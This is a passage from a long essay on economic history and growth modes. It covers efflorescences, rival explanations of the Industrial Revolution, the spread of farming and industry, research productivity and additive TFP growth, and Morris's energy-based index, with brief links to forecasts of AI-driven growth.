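Incomes had risen for a century or more in other places before they did in England. Historians call such episodes efflorescences, and Bouscasse and colleagues list ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age as examples.

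The Dutch Republic was the closest case to Britain in time and place. It caught up with Italy in income per person and then passed it as trade opened with Asia and the Americas. Mokyr attributes the end of its growth in the eighteenth century to the huge public debt left by wars, trade restrictions imposed by larger neighbours, and privileged groups at home who used their position to extract income instead of creating it. China grew considerably under the Song dynasty (960–1279), but its wealth attracted invasions by the Jurchen and the Mongols. Mokyr argues that wars could end this sort of growth by destroying the trade and good government it relied on, and that even in peace it would have slowed without continued technological progress.

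The Malthusian response of population to higher wages set another limit, though it worked slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England took between 100 and 350 years to recover half of a population loss, so a society could stay prosperous for generations without having escaped the Malthusian economy.

England's early growth might have faded in the same way. When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for changes in the number of days people worked, they find productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800. According to their formula, productivity growth at that rate would eventually have raised wages to only about twice what they would have been without it. With land's weight at its 1860 level and productivity growing by 6 per cent a decade, wages would eventually reach at least ten times their no-growth level. An observer in 1700 would have had little reason to expect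 England to do better than the Dutch.

A forecaster who leaves out efflorescences and studies only the two completed transitions will overestimate how often a promising acceleration leads to a new growth mode. But nobody knows how many efflorescences could have become industrial revolutions, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable failure rate.

### Crops from the Americas

World population also grew after 1500 for reasons unrelated to industry. In the Columbian exchange, ships carried plants, animals and diseases between the Americas and the Old World. Epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas, but maize, potatoes and sweet potatoes let Old World farmers grow more food on the same land, or farm land where older crops grew poorly.

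If land's share of output is a third, as in Kremer's model, crops that raise productivity by 20 per cent eventually support 73 per cent more people. Spread over two centuries, that increase adds nearly 0.3 per cent a year to population growth. The boost is temporary, but it is easy to mistake for part of a longer trend.

The new crops explain less about why growth began in England. In their 2010 working paper *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, which preceded their book of the same name, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues report that potatoes became an important crop in England only during the eighteenth century, well after productivity had begun to grow.

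### Why it happened

Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because wages were unusually high and coal was cheap. London's growth made firewood expensive, so shipping coal from Newcastle became worthwhile, and coal mining spread. Trade and productive farms kept wages high. Machines that saved labour and burned coal therefore became profitable in Britain first, which would explain why other countries were slow to adopt them. Evidence that the same machines would have been profitable at French prices, or that they mostly replaced very low-paid workers, would count against Allen's explanation. He also relies on seventeenth-century growth to explain the high wages, so his account can't explain how that growth began.

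E. A. Wrigley emphasises that coal freed the economy from depending on land for energy. Coal supplied 7 of the 65 petajoules of energy that England and Wales used in 1560, 84 of 169 in 1700, and 1,689 of 1,835 in 1850. Replacing the coal of 1850 with wood would have taken about 75 times as much firewood as people burned in 1700. This is strong evidence that growth on a nineteenth-century scale needed fossil fuel or something like it. Wrigley would be wrong if an economy had sustained such growth on wood and muscle. A coal-rich region that stayed poor would show that coal was not enough. Productivity rose by about a third between 1600 and 1680, before any steam engines were at work, which suggests that coal kept growth going rather than starting it.

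Kenneth Pomeranz attributes Britain's lead to colonies as well as coal. He argues that the most advanced parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. Britain escaped this shortage because it had accessible coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the work. His case would fail if England had already been far ahead of those parts of China. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) offers him limited support. It attributes a large share of the rise of England and the Low Countries over southern Europe to Atlantic trade, but it compares parts of Europe with each other, not with China. Spain also had a vast American empire and still fell behind, so colonies alone can't have been enough.

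Joel Mokyr argues that the growth of useful knowledge was the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. Earlier inventors often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, which made it hard to improve. In the eighteenth century, scientists and skilled craftsmen began to exchange ideas through bodies such as the Royal Society and to test their methods by experiment. Water power, for example, had improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then advanced quickly once engineers applied mathematics and careful measurement to it. Textiles are the main difficulty for this explanation, because the new spinning machines used only principles the ancient Greeks would have understood, and several famous inventors had little formal training.

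*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tests Mokyr's account by using English publications to measure knowledge of nature and knowledge of techniques. Both grew slowly after 1700 and much faster by mid-century, with knowledge of techniques accelerating more. This pattern fits the later acceleration of growth well, but the test can't settle what started productivity growth around 1600 because its main analysis excludes works published before 1650.

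Douglass North and Barry Weingast attribute England's growth to its political institutions. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament and the courts limited the Crown's power, which made property safer and investment more attractive. The timing is a serious problem for this as an explanation of how growth began. Using the simple version of their model, Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity grew by 4.2 per cent a decade between 1640 and 1680 and by 4.5 per cent a decade between 1680 and 1810, with no sharp rise in the growth rate after the revolution. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights, so growth could come before the political change.

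Knowing when growth started rules out some single causes but leaves many others. The decades around 1600 also followed the Reformation and the spread of printing, and saw rising literacy, a boom in foreign trade and very rapid growth in London. One of these may have started growth, and coal or science may have kept it from fading. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, judges that the evidence has improved considerably but that the cause of faster technological progress remains controversial.

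The disagreement between Mokyr and Wrigley limits what we can infer about AI from the Industrial Revolution. A technology that speeds up discovery resembles the revolution's original cause if Mokyr is right, but if Wrigley is right, faster discovery may achieve much less unless it also removes the constraint set by the scarcest input.

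## How local accelerations became global ones

Farming and industry each began in a few places, while most of the world kept growing at its old rate. The world growth rate averages the fast places with the slow ones, so it can rise gradually even when growth in the fast places jumps.

### A fast region in a slow world

Suppose a region produces 1 per cent of world output and its growth suddenly rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent a year, while everywhere else continues at 0.1 per cent. World growth is then

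world growth = 0.1% + 2.9% × the region's share of output

In the last column of the table, which adds adoption, a tenth of the remaining slow economy switches to 3 per cent growth at the end of every fifty years.

| Year | Region's share | World growth per year | World growth with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.22% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 15% | 0.53% | 1.43% |
| 150 | 42% | 1.33% | 2.42% |
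| 200 | 75% | 2.28% | 2.85% |
| 250 | 93% | 2.79% | 2.97% |

The region's growth rate rises thirtyfold immediately, but world growth rises only from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent, a change far too small to detect in any historical series. The region takes about 160 years to reach half of world output. Adoption of the new mode elsewhere brings the world's acceleration forward by roughly fifty years, although the mode itself grows no faster.

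The example also bears on whether growth accelerated in separate steps or along a smooth curve. Without adoption, world output grows about 2.5-fold between years 150 and 200, and its growth rate rises 1.7-fold. This implies a scale effect B of about 0.6, close to Roodman's 0.55, even though neither part of this imaginary world grows faster as it gets larger. The match is brief, since B would be about 2 in the fifty years before and below 0.2 in the fifty years after. Still, averaging alone could make the world growth rate climb smoothly for a century or two, with no feedback between population and ideas.

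If the slower group does not adopt the faster group's methods, the number of years the faster group takes to grow from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths is about 4.4 divided by the difference between their annual growth rates. That is roughly 150 years here. At the rates Downey and colleagues found for European farming and forager sites, farmers would have needed about 5,500 years.

### The spread of farming

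Farming began in many places at very different times. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven independent centres of domestication. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates the first domestic maize to about 9,000 years ago in Mexico and its arrival in South America to about 6,500 years ago. In northern China, two kinds of millet had begun to adapt to cultivation by 6,500 years ago, and rice followed in central China about 500 years later, according to *Unravelling domestication*. World population growth therefore combines several accelerations that began thousands of years apart, so it would have sped up gradually even if each had been sudden.

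The best measurements of how farming spread from one centre come from Europe. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the radiocarbon dates of 53 early farming sites with their distances from likely origins in the Near East, and found an average advance of about one kilometre a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, repeated the comparison with 735 sites and found a rate of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, with no overall tendency to speed up or slow down. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe.

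Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady pace as a wave of advance. Farmers on the edge of the settled area have many children, some of whom move a short distance in any direction and start again. Pinhasi and colleagues used a version that allows for the years children spend with their parents before moving:

v = √(a × m / T) / (1 + a × T / 2)

Here v is the speed of the front in kilometres a year, a is the growth rate of population at the front, m is the average squared distance people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. With growth of 3.2 per cent a year, an m of 1,500 square kilometres and generations of 32 years, the front advances by 0.8 kilometres a year. Plausible values give speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, which fits the archaeological evidence well.

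Stone Age pioneers multiplying at about 3 per cent a year would have doubled in number in 23 years, not much longer than world output takes today. That rate is startling for the period, but it is an assumption about early farmers, based on anthropological studies of other populations. Growth that fast could have lasted only until the local land filled up, which is why whole regions grew far more slowly.

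When farming spreads at a constant speed, the farmed area also grows by a smaller percentage each year. If farming spreads in a circle whose radius increases by one kilometre a year, the farmed area grows by 2 per cent a year when the radius is 100 kilometres, by 0.2 per cent at 1,000 kilometres and by 0.07 per cent at 3,000. The last figure matches the annual growth of world population between 5000 BC and AD 1 in McEvedy and Jones's estimates. The match is partly luck, because farming had many centres and coastlines are irregular, but it shows how a slow world rate can reflect how fast farmers moved and resettled more than how productive their farms were.

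### Migration or adoption

Farming seems to have spread across Europe mainly because farmers moved, rather than because foragers copied them. Archaeologists argued about this for decades, until ancient DNA largely settled it. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated farmers and foragers who moved, had children and sometimes learned from one another. They then looked for the rate of learning that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 ancient Europeans.

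Ancestry is very sensitive to learning, because a forager who takes up farming at the front joins a fast-growing population and has descendants who carry the advance onwards. In a simple version of the simulation, a learning rate above 0.3 per cent a year left farmer ancestry below half across most of the map. The actual share in Neolithic Europe was about 80 per cent, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*. LaPolice and colleagues' best estimate is that about one farmer in a thousand at the front converted a forager each year, which sped up the advance by only about 0.5 per cent. The other 20 per cent of ancestry therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of Europe's farming spread by imitation.

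The speed of the front alone could not have decided the question, because widely different learning rates produced almost the same speed. The front was also less orderly than the one-kilometre average suggests. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, modelled the route from Anatolia into central Europe using 67 ancient genomes. In their best estimate, about 2 per cent of farmers' moves were long jumps, averaging 800 kilometres. About 4 per cent of simulations with long jumps put people in all the places and periods the genomes came from, compared with only 0.03 per cent of those without.

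Tsoupas and colleagues also found that farmers and foragers increasingly mixed for perhaps 1,750 years after farming reached a place, though that estimate is imprecise. The two ways of life overlapped for more than 3,000 years between the Balkans and Denmark. Other continents had different histories. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* attributes the spread in southern Africa mainly to foragers who adopted the new way of life themselves.

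### The spread of industry

Industry spread mostly by adoption. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), Rostow traced the preconditions for industrial take-off to western Europe in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. *Historical growth modelling* recounts that he dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802 and thought Turkey, Argentina, China and India were still taking off when he wrote. His date for Britain reflects the older belief that growth there jumped suddenly.

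*The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, 2012) used a more mechanical test, which was to find the first year in which a country's industrial output had grown by more than 5 per cent a year on average over the previous ten years. The table shows the first and fifth countries to pass the test in each poorer region, and how many percentage points a year faster or slower the region's industry grew than that of the United States, Germany and Britain.

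| Region | First country | Fifth country | 1870–89 | 1890–1913 | 1950–72 | 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern and eastern Europe | Finland and Russia, 1880 | Spain, 1884 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| Latin America | Chile, 1881 | Mexico, 1902 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Asia | Japan, 1899 | Korea, 1921 | −1.4 | +0.8 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | South Africa, 1924 | Zambia, 1966 | no data | no data | 0.0 | +0.7 |
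| Middle East and North Africa | Turkey, 1931 | Egypt, 1962 | −1.7 | −2.3 | +2.7 | +1.3 |

The earliest dates are inexact. The data start in 1870, so 1880 is the first year in which any country could pass the test, and Finland and Russia may have qualified sooner. Countries also tended to collect industrial statistics only once they had some industry, so the regional averages probably leave out the slowest countries. Passing the test did not guarantee lasting growth. Zimbabwe passed in 1951, but its industrial output shrank by 3.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2007.

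Later starters often grew faster than Britain had. *National and International Variations* gives an index of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 87 in 1880, and Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, taking 53 years instead of 80. The contrast in income per person is wider. At the rates in Broadberry's table, Britain's rose by about 80 per cent in the century after the 1750s. By the usual estimates, Japan's doubled in about 34 years from 1885, and South Korea's in about 11 years from 1966. Asterisk's *Why Isn’t the Whole World Rich?* notes that by 2020 South Korea's output per person nearly equalled Britain's.

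Economists use the term catch-up growth for the growth a latecomer can achieve by buying machines and copying methods that took the leaders generations to develop. Bénétrix and colleagues add that cheaper transport eventually let countries without coal or iron import them. Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, Lucas (2000) simulated the spread of technology between countries. His simulation matched the main trends in average world growth and in inequality between countries.

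### The gap between regions

Because industry arrived at different dates, a modest gap in incomes became a huge one. Bénétrix and colleagues, using Maddison's figures, put western European incomes at about 2.7 times African ones in 1820 and more than five times by 1913. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimates that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose from about 9 to 1 in 1870 to 45 to 1 in 1990. He inferred the poor countries' earlier incomes without historical accounts. People need some minimum income to survive, so countries that were still very poor in 1990 can't have been much poorer in 1870. This makes his result more reliable than most claims about nineteenth-century incomes.

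Some places lost industry as others gained it. In the index of industrial output per person, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913, and India from 7 to 2. Falling freight costs at first held back the spread of industrial production, because they exposed Chinese and Indian workshops to competition from goods made in European factories and encouraged poorer regions to export crops and raw materials instead of manufacturing.

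The gap in industry began to narrow well before the gap in incomes. In *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Poor Periphery 1870–2007* (2015), Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson find that less industrialised countries tended to have faster manufacturing growth per person between 1920 and 1990. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018), found that poorer countries on average began to catch up in income only around 1990, weakly at first and then strongly.

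Averaging within countries also explains at least part of the delay. If industry makes up 5 per cent of an economy and grows by 7 per cent a year while everything else grows by 1 per cent, the whole economy grows by only 1.3 per cent. Countries can also catch up on average while some barely do so. Asterisk calculates that, at current growth rates, the poorest countries would need about 700 years to reach American living standards.

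### What a world doubling time measures

The doubling time of the world economy depends both on how fast a new mode of growth proceeds where it has been adopted and on how fast it spreads. For farming, the growth rate could be 3 per cent a year among pioneers, 0.17 per cent in the newly farmed European regions that Downey and colleagues studied, or 0.07 per cent for the world, depending on where it is measured. For industry, the recent world rate of 3.7 per cent includes catch-up growth, which isn't available to the leading economies and will fade if the others catch up.

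The roughly fiftyfold speed-up in world growth from farming to industry combines two changes. Industrial economies kept growing after their land had filled up, and industry spread much faster than farming. Farming took more than 3,000 years to spread across Europe, while rapid industrial growth reached every inhabited continent within about 150 years of Britain's take-off. A forecaster who extrapolates from the ratio of world doubling times projects both changes forward without separating them.

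A sufficiently fast growth mode could come to dominate the world economy with little adoption outside the place or sector where it began. A sector that started at 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year would produce half of the total in about seven years if the rest kept growing at 3.7 per cent. The sector would have to keep up that pace as it grew, which early farmers could not do once their land was full. How quickly people adopt AI is a separate question from how quickly it improves.

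Local histories offer more cases than the two world transitions, but they are evidence about different questions. The eleven or more centres of domestication suggest that farming was likely to arise somewhere once conditions allowed, although they are not fully independent cases, because the end of the ice age affected them all. Dozens of countries have industrialised, and nearly all of them could copy Britain or one another. Their histories are good evidence about how fast a known technology spreads, but only Britain industrialised without an example to follow.

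## National accounts since 1870 and steady growth at the frontier

Countries that industrialised after Britain could grow quickly by copying existing methods, but growth at the technological frontier depends on how fast people find and apply new ones. The United States has been the frontier economy for most of the period since 1870, and it overtook Britain in income per person around 1910 (Philippon 2023, *Additive Growth*). This period is the best measured in the record, and American income per person shows no lasting acceleration in it. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, it has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which amounts to 4.3 doublings, or a nearly twentyfold rise.

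Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that Thomas Edison was starting his experiments with electric light in the 1870s, and that within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. He also lists the engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and internet that followed. Many of these inventions automated part of research, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 per cent. If so, the steady growth rate doesn't show that they had little effect, because growth might have fallen without them.

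The 2 per cent is an average. Incomes collapsed in the Great Depression and rebounded during the Second World War. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, recovered between 1996 and 2004, and then slowed again. The economist Robert Gordon considers that recovery a blip.

Other rich economies have done no better. The table gives Philippon's figures for the average yearly gain in total factor productivity (TFP), as a percentage of the American level in 1947.

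| Economy | Yearly gain, 1947–1990 | Yearly gain, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

TFP in the euro area and Japan rose by more than in the United States while they were catching up, and then by much less. The slowdown was bigger than the end of catch-up growth would explain. Even in Sweden, where TFP rose by more after 1990 than before, the percentage gain was smaller because TFP had risen so much in the meantime.

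Growth in world output was less steady. It rose to about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 3.6 per cent by the 2010s. Population growth and catch-up growth account for much of that rise and fall, so it is compatible with steady growth at the frontier. However, growth modes are defined by total output rather than income per person. Growth in total American output has slowed since the nineteenth century because population growth has slowed a great deal, even though income per person has kept growing at about the same rate.

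### Research effort and research productivity

Steady growth is puzzling if more researchers find more ideas, because the number of researchers has risen enormously. The usual answer is the semi-endogenous theory of growth, in which growth comes from research but ideas get harder to find, so that steady growth requires ever more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provide the standard measurement. Their version of the idea production function is

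growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth stays constant only if S rises just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), which means that

growth rate of A = growth rate of S / β

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in the United States by dividing national spending on "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This spending is mostly on research and development (R&D) but includes software, books and films. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, which had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of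 23 in that decline, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

These figures imply a β of 3.4 for the whole economy, but β varies so widely between fields that this value is a poor guide to any single technology. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet β for chips is only 0.2, because research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while chip density grew by 35 per cent. Research productivity fell that fast because chip firms expanded research so quickly.

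Growth that depends on a rising number of researchers is vulnerable to a slowdown in that rise. With a β of 3.4, research effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year supports TFP growth of about 1.3 per cent. If effort stopped growing, the equation implies that TFP growth would halve in about 23 years and fall to a quarter of its starting rate in about 70. Research effort can't outgrow the workforce indefinitely, and birth rates have fallen. If the workforce and research effort both grew by half a per cent a year, TFP growth would eventually be only about 0.15 per cent.

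### Whether ideas are what got scarcer

Studies of other countries mostly match the American result. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes work by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that found a comparable decline in research productivity among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found falling research productivity in manufacturing in all five countries they studied. Their results for information services were mixed. In Germany, TFP growth per researcher in that sector was higher in 2006–2015 than in the previous decade.

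The main challenge to Bloom and colleagues is that they infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts ideas more directly, by matching patents to all American firms with employees from 1977 onwards. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. When a firm increased its R&D spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent by the end. Firms with more patent growth also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. However, the growth left over after allowing for patents declined.

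*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also finds that the returns to R&D have risen sharply. But rivals' research has become more effective too, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner and adds less to productivity over its life. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets instead, citing evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

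Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the alternative explanations too. But both sides accept the basic pattern. In Fort and colleagues' firm data, R&D has tripled since 1977 while growth has stayed roughly flat.

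The dispute matters for AI because a very large supply of artificial researchers would help most if a shortage of ideas limits growth, and less if firms already have good ideas that they fail to turn into output.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Productivity growth may never have been exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a roughly constant amount each year, instead of a constant percentage. (The first author is Callum Jones, not Charles.) Since 1947, American TFP has risen each year by about 2.5 per cent of its 1947 level. Growth was therefore about 2.5 per cent a year at first, 1.25 per cent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1 per cent after 60. Under this model the next doubling takes 80 years and the one after that 160, whereas under hyperbolic growth each doubling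 takes less time than the last.

They compared the additive and exponential models on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946. Both models allow the trend to drift over time. For each year, they estimated the trend from the data up to that year and used it to forecast TFP ten years ahead, as a range of outcomes with probabilities. A model scored well if it had given a high probability to what actually happened. They began with a 90 per cent probability on the exponential model and updated it with the formula

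weight on additive model = 0.1 × e^(D/4) / (0.1 × e^(D/4) + 0.9)

where D is the additive model's lead in total log score. A lead of 20, for example, gives a weight of 94 per cent. Dividing D by 4 makes the result more cautious, because the standard formula assumes that one of the two models is exactly right. The weight stayed near 10 per cent until about the 1970s and was close to 100 per cent by 2022. The additive model's typical error ten years ahead was 0.26, against 0.40 for the exponential model, in units of 1890 TFP.

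The additive model also had smaller forecast errors in 22 of 23 countries. (The paper's text gives Ireland as the exception, but its table shows Greece.) TFP in Taiwan and South Korea rose nearly linearly, even during their economic miracles. The result for China was ambiguous because its growth increased sharply around 1980.

As a further test, Callum Jones and colleagues examined ten-year productivity forecasts that professional forecasters have made since 1992. The forecasts fit the additive model better than the exponential one, and where the forecasts and the additive model differed, the model was more accurate. This is weaker evidence, since forecasters who lower their forecast growth rate after each disappointing decade will appear to believe in additive growth even if they don't.

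To see how often exponential growth would produce this pattern by chance, Philippon simulated 5,000 exponential histories as long as the postwar record. The additive model won by as much as it did in the real data in about 2 per cent of them, and in 4 per cent of those in which growth happened to slow. That second group included histories with even tiny slowdowns, so the 4 per cent understates how often the additive model would win by that much in exponential histories that slowed as much as the real one.

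The comparison is persuasive evidence that percentage growth in TFP has fallen since the mid-twentieth century, but weaker evidence for a general rule that TFP rises by the same amount each year. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models in which the yearly gains grow slowly, and Fort and colleagues take their patent results as an indirect sign that the supply of ideas does not grow additively. Additive growth also leaves the puzzle about research unsolved. If research effort rose 23-fold while the yearly gain stayed the same, each unit of effort now adds about a 23rd of what it once did.

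### Breaks in 1650, 1830 and 1930

The yearly gain has not been constant throughout modern history. Philippon combined British data up to 1930 with American data after that and found that the gain jumped at three dates. The table also shows the growth rates his figures imply at the start and end of each period, with TFP in 1930 set at 100.

| Period | Yearly gain | Growth at start | Growth at end |
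|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

The 1830 break fits Crafts's finding that British TFP growth rose clearly only after that date. The earlier figures are rough, because Philippon calculated them from income per person without data on hours worked, and people may have worked longer. The ninefold jump in 1930 is too large, since part of it comes from switching countries. In the American data alone, the yearly gain rose about three and a half times between the 1930s and 1950.

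Philippon attributes the 1930 break to the large-scale use of electricity, which came about fifty years after Edison's experiments. This conflicts with the claim that electricity left the growth rate unchanged. They disagree partly because total factor productivity (TFP), unlike income per person, allows for the fall in hours worked when the Depression put millions out of work just as productivity took off. The 2 per cent line also averages over long swings in growth. In the exponential model of Callum Jones and colleagues, trend TFP growth is about 1.5 per cent before the 1930s, then rises to around 2 per cent, and declines from the 1970s.

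Even steady percentage growth in GDP might not come from an underlying process that grows exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that introducing a constant number of new goods each year can produce lasting percentage growth in measured GDP, if the goods' prices and quantities follow a typical product life cycle.

### What follows from a long steady period

The 150 years without a lasting acceleration look like much weaker evidence that the next growth mode is far off when they are measured in doublings rather than years. At Hanson's farming-era rate of one doubling every 909 years, output grew by about 8 per cent in a century. At 3.7 per cent a year, the world's average rate between 2000 and 2019, it would grow 38-fold in the same time. American income has doubled 4.3 times since 1870. That many doublings would have taken about 3,900 years at the farming rate,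 and farming lasted longer than that before industry replaced it. If every doubling carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a new mode, 4.3 doublings would still pass without one about 64 per cent of the time.

A better argument for a distant transition is based on how many technologies have failed to speed up growth, rather than how many years have passed without a speedup. Electricity, engines and computers could each plausibly have sped up growth, and on Charles Jones's reading none of them did. But there have been only a few such technologies, and on Philippon's reading electricity did speed up growth.

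The idea of a pause within a longer acceleration fits the world totals better than it fits the frontier. World growth sped up until the 1960s and then slowed, and Roodman's series contains an earlier lull that lasted more than five doublings. But American income per person was already growing at about 2 per cent a year while world population growth was still accelerating. Something would also have to end the pause, since richer societies no longer turn extra output into extra people.

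The world may be in the middle of a long growth mode. If so, as the Metaculus essay argued, steady growth now is weak evidence about when the mode will end.

If people continue to do the research, the best-supported forecast is a gradual slowdown in growth. TFP growth has already fallen in the United States, and further in the euro area and Japan, and research effort can't keep growing faster than the workforce. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems took over much of the research. A slowdown also wouldn't rule out a later acceleration. In Philippon's figures, growth roughly halved in the century before 1930, then rose to its highest rate in the series.

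## Energy use and social development as other measures of acceleration

National accounts value output in prices, which mean little for the Stone Age. If growth accelerated, the change should also appear in quantities measured without prices. Energy use is the most basic of these. Some researchers have also scored societies on their size, organisation and technology.

### Morris's index of social development

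In *Social Development*, the archaeologist Ian Morris (2010) tried to explain why the West came to dominate the world by scoring the leading regions of East and West from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. He defined social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. His index has four parts. Energy capture is all the food, fuel and raw materials used per person. Organisation is the size of the largest city. War-making covers armies and weapons, and information technology covers literacy, numeracy and the means of communication.

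On each part, the region that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and all other scores are proportional. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day in 2000, so one point equals 920 kcal. The British figure of 38,000 kcal for 1800 converts to about 41 points. The table gives Morris's scores for the West.

| Date | Energy | Organisation | War-making | Information | Total | Energy's share |
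|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 8.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | nearly 100% |
| AD 1 | 33.8 | 9.4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.3 | 78% |
| 1800 | 41.4 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 50.6 | 82% |
| 1900 | 100.3 | 61.8 | 5 | 3.2 | 170.2 | 59% |
| 2000 | 250 | 156.4 | 250 | 250 | 906.4 | 28% |

Energy dominates the early scores because it has grown the least since then. Between 1800 and 2000 it rose sixfold, while war-making rose 500-fold and information technology about 860-fold, so those two score almost no points at earlier dates. Eric Jones, reviewing Morris's *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), also noted that energy contributes the most to the combined result.

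Morris weighted the four parts equally because he saw no good reason to favour any of them. The choice matters little before 1800, when energy makes up over three-quarters of the total, but a great deal afterwards. The whole index doubled every 57 years in the nineteenth century and every 41 years in the twentieth, while energy per person barely accelerated, doubling every 78 years and then every 76.

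Much of the extra speed comes from multipliers that Morris chose. For Japan in 1900, he multiplied a literacy score of 30 by 0.01, because communication there was still largely pre-electrical. For 2000, he multiplied a score of 100 by 1.89 to allow for electronic media. Japan's information score therefore rose 630-fold, although its literacy score only slightly more than tripled. Few people would deny that computers made a huge difference, but the evidence doesn't establish how large the multipliers should be, so the energy figures are a better test of acceleration.

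### Doubling times for energy

The totals in the table are Morris's energy figures for the West at five dates, multiplied by world population estimates, mostly from McEvedy and Jones. They show how much energy the world would have used if everyone had used as much as people in the leading region. Each doubling time is the average from that date to the next.

| Date | Kcal per person per day | Doubling time, years | Population, millions | Total, billion kcal per day | Doubling time, years |
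|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 5,000 | 7,400 | 4 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 5000 BC | 8,000 | 2,600 | 5 | 40 | 710 |
| AD 1 | 31,000 | 6,100 | 170 | 5,270 | 670 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 77 | 900 | 34,200 | 37 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | | 6,080 | 1,398,000 | |

The industrial transition is clear in energy use per person, which doubled every 4,000 years on average between 10,000 BC and 1800 and every 77 years after that, about fifty times faster. The start of farming is much harder to see. Morris estimates that energy use per person rose from 4,000 to 5,000 kcal between 14,000 and 10,000 BC, a doubling time of 12,400 years, and early farming less than doubled that pace.

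Energy per person also did not grow steadily under farming. It fell from 31,000 kcal in Roman times to 25,000 by 700, and did not pass its Roman peak until the seventeenth century. The Chinese figure reached 30,000 around 1100 and was still about 30,000 four centuries later. Morris describes a ceiling slightly above 30,000 kcal that farming societies could not pass until they learned to use fossil fuels. This also fits Garfinkel's rising ceiling better than a steady growth mode.

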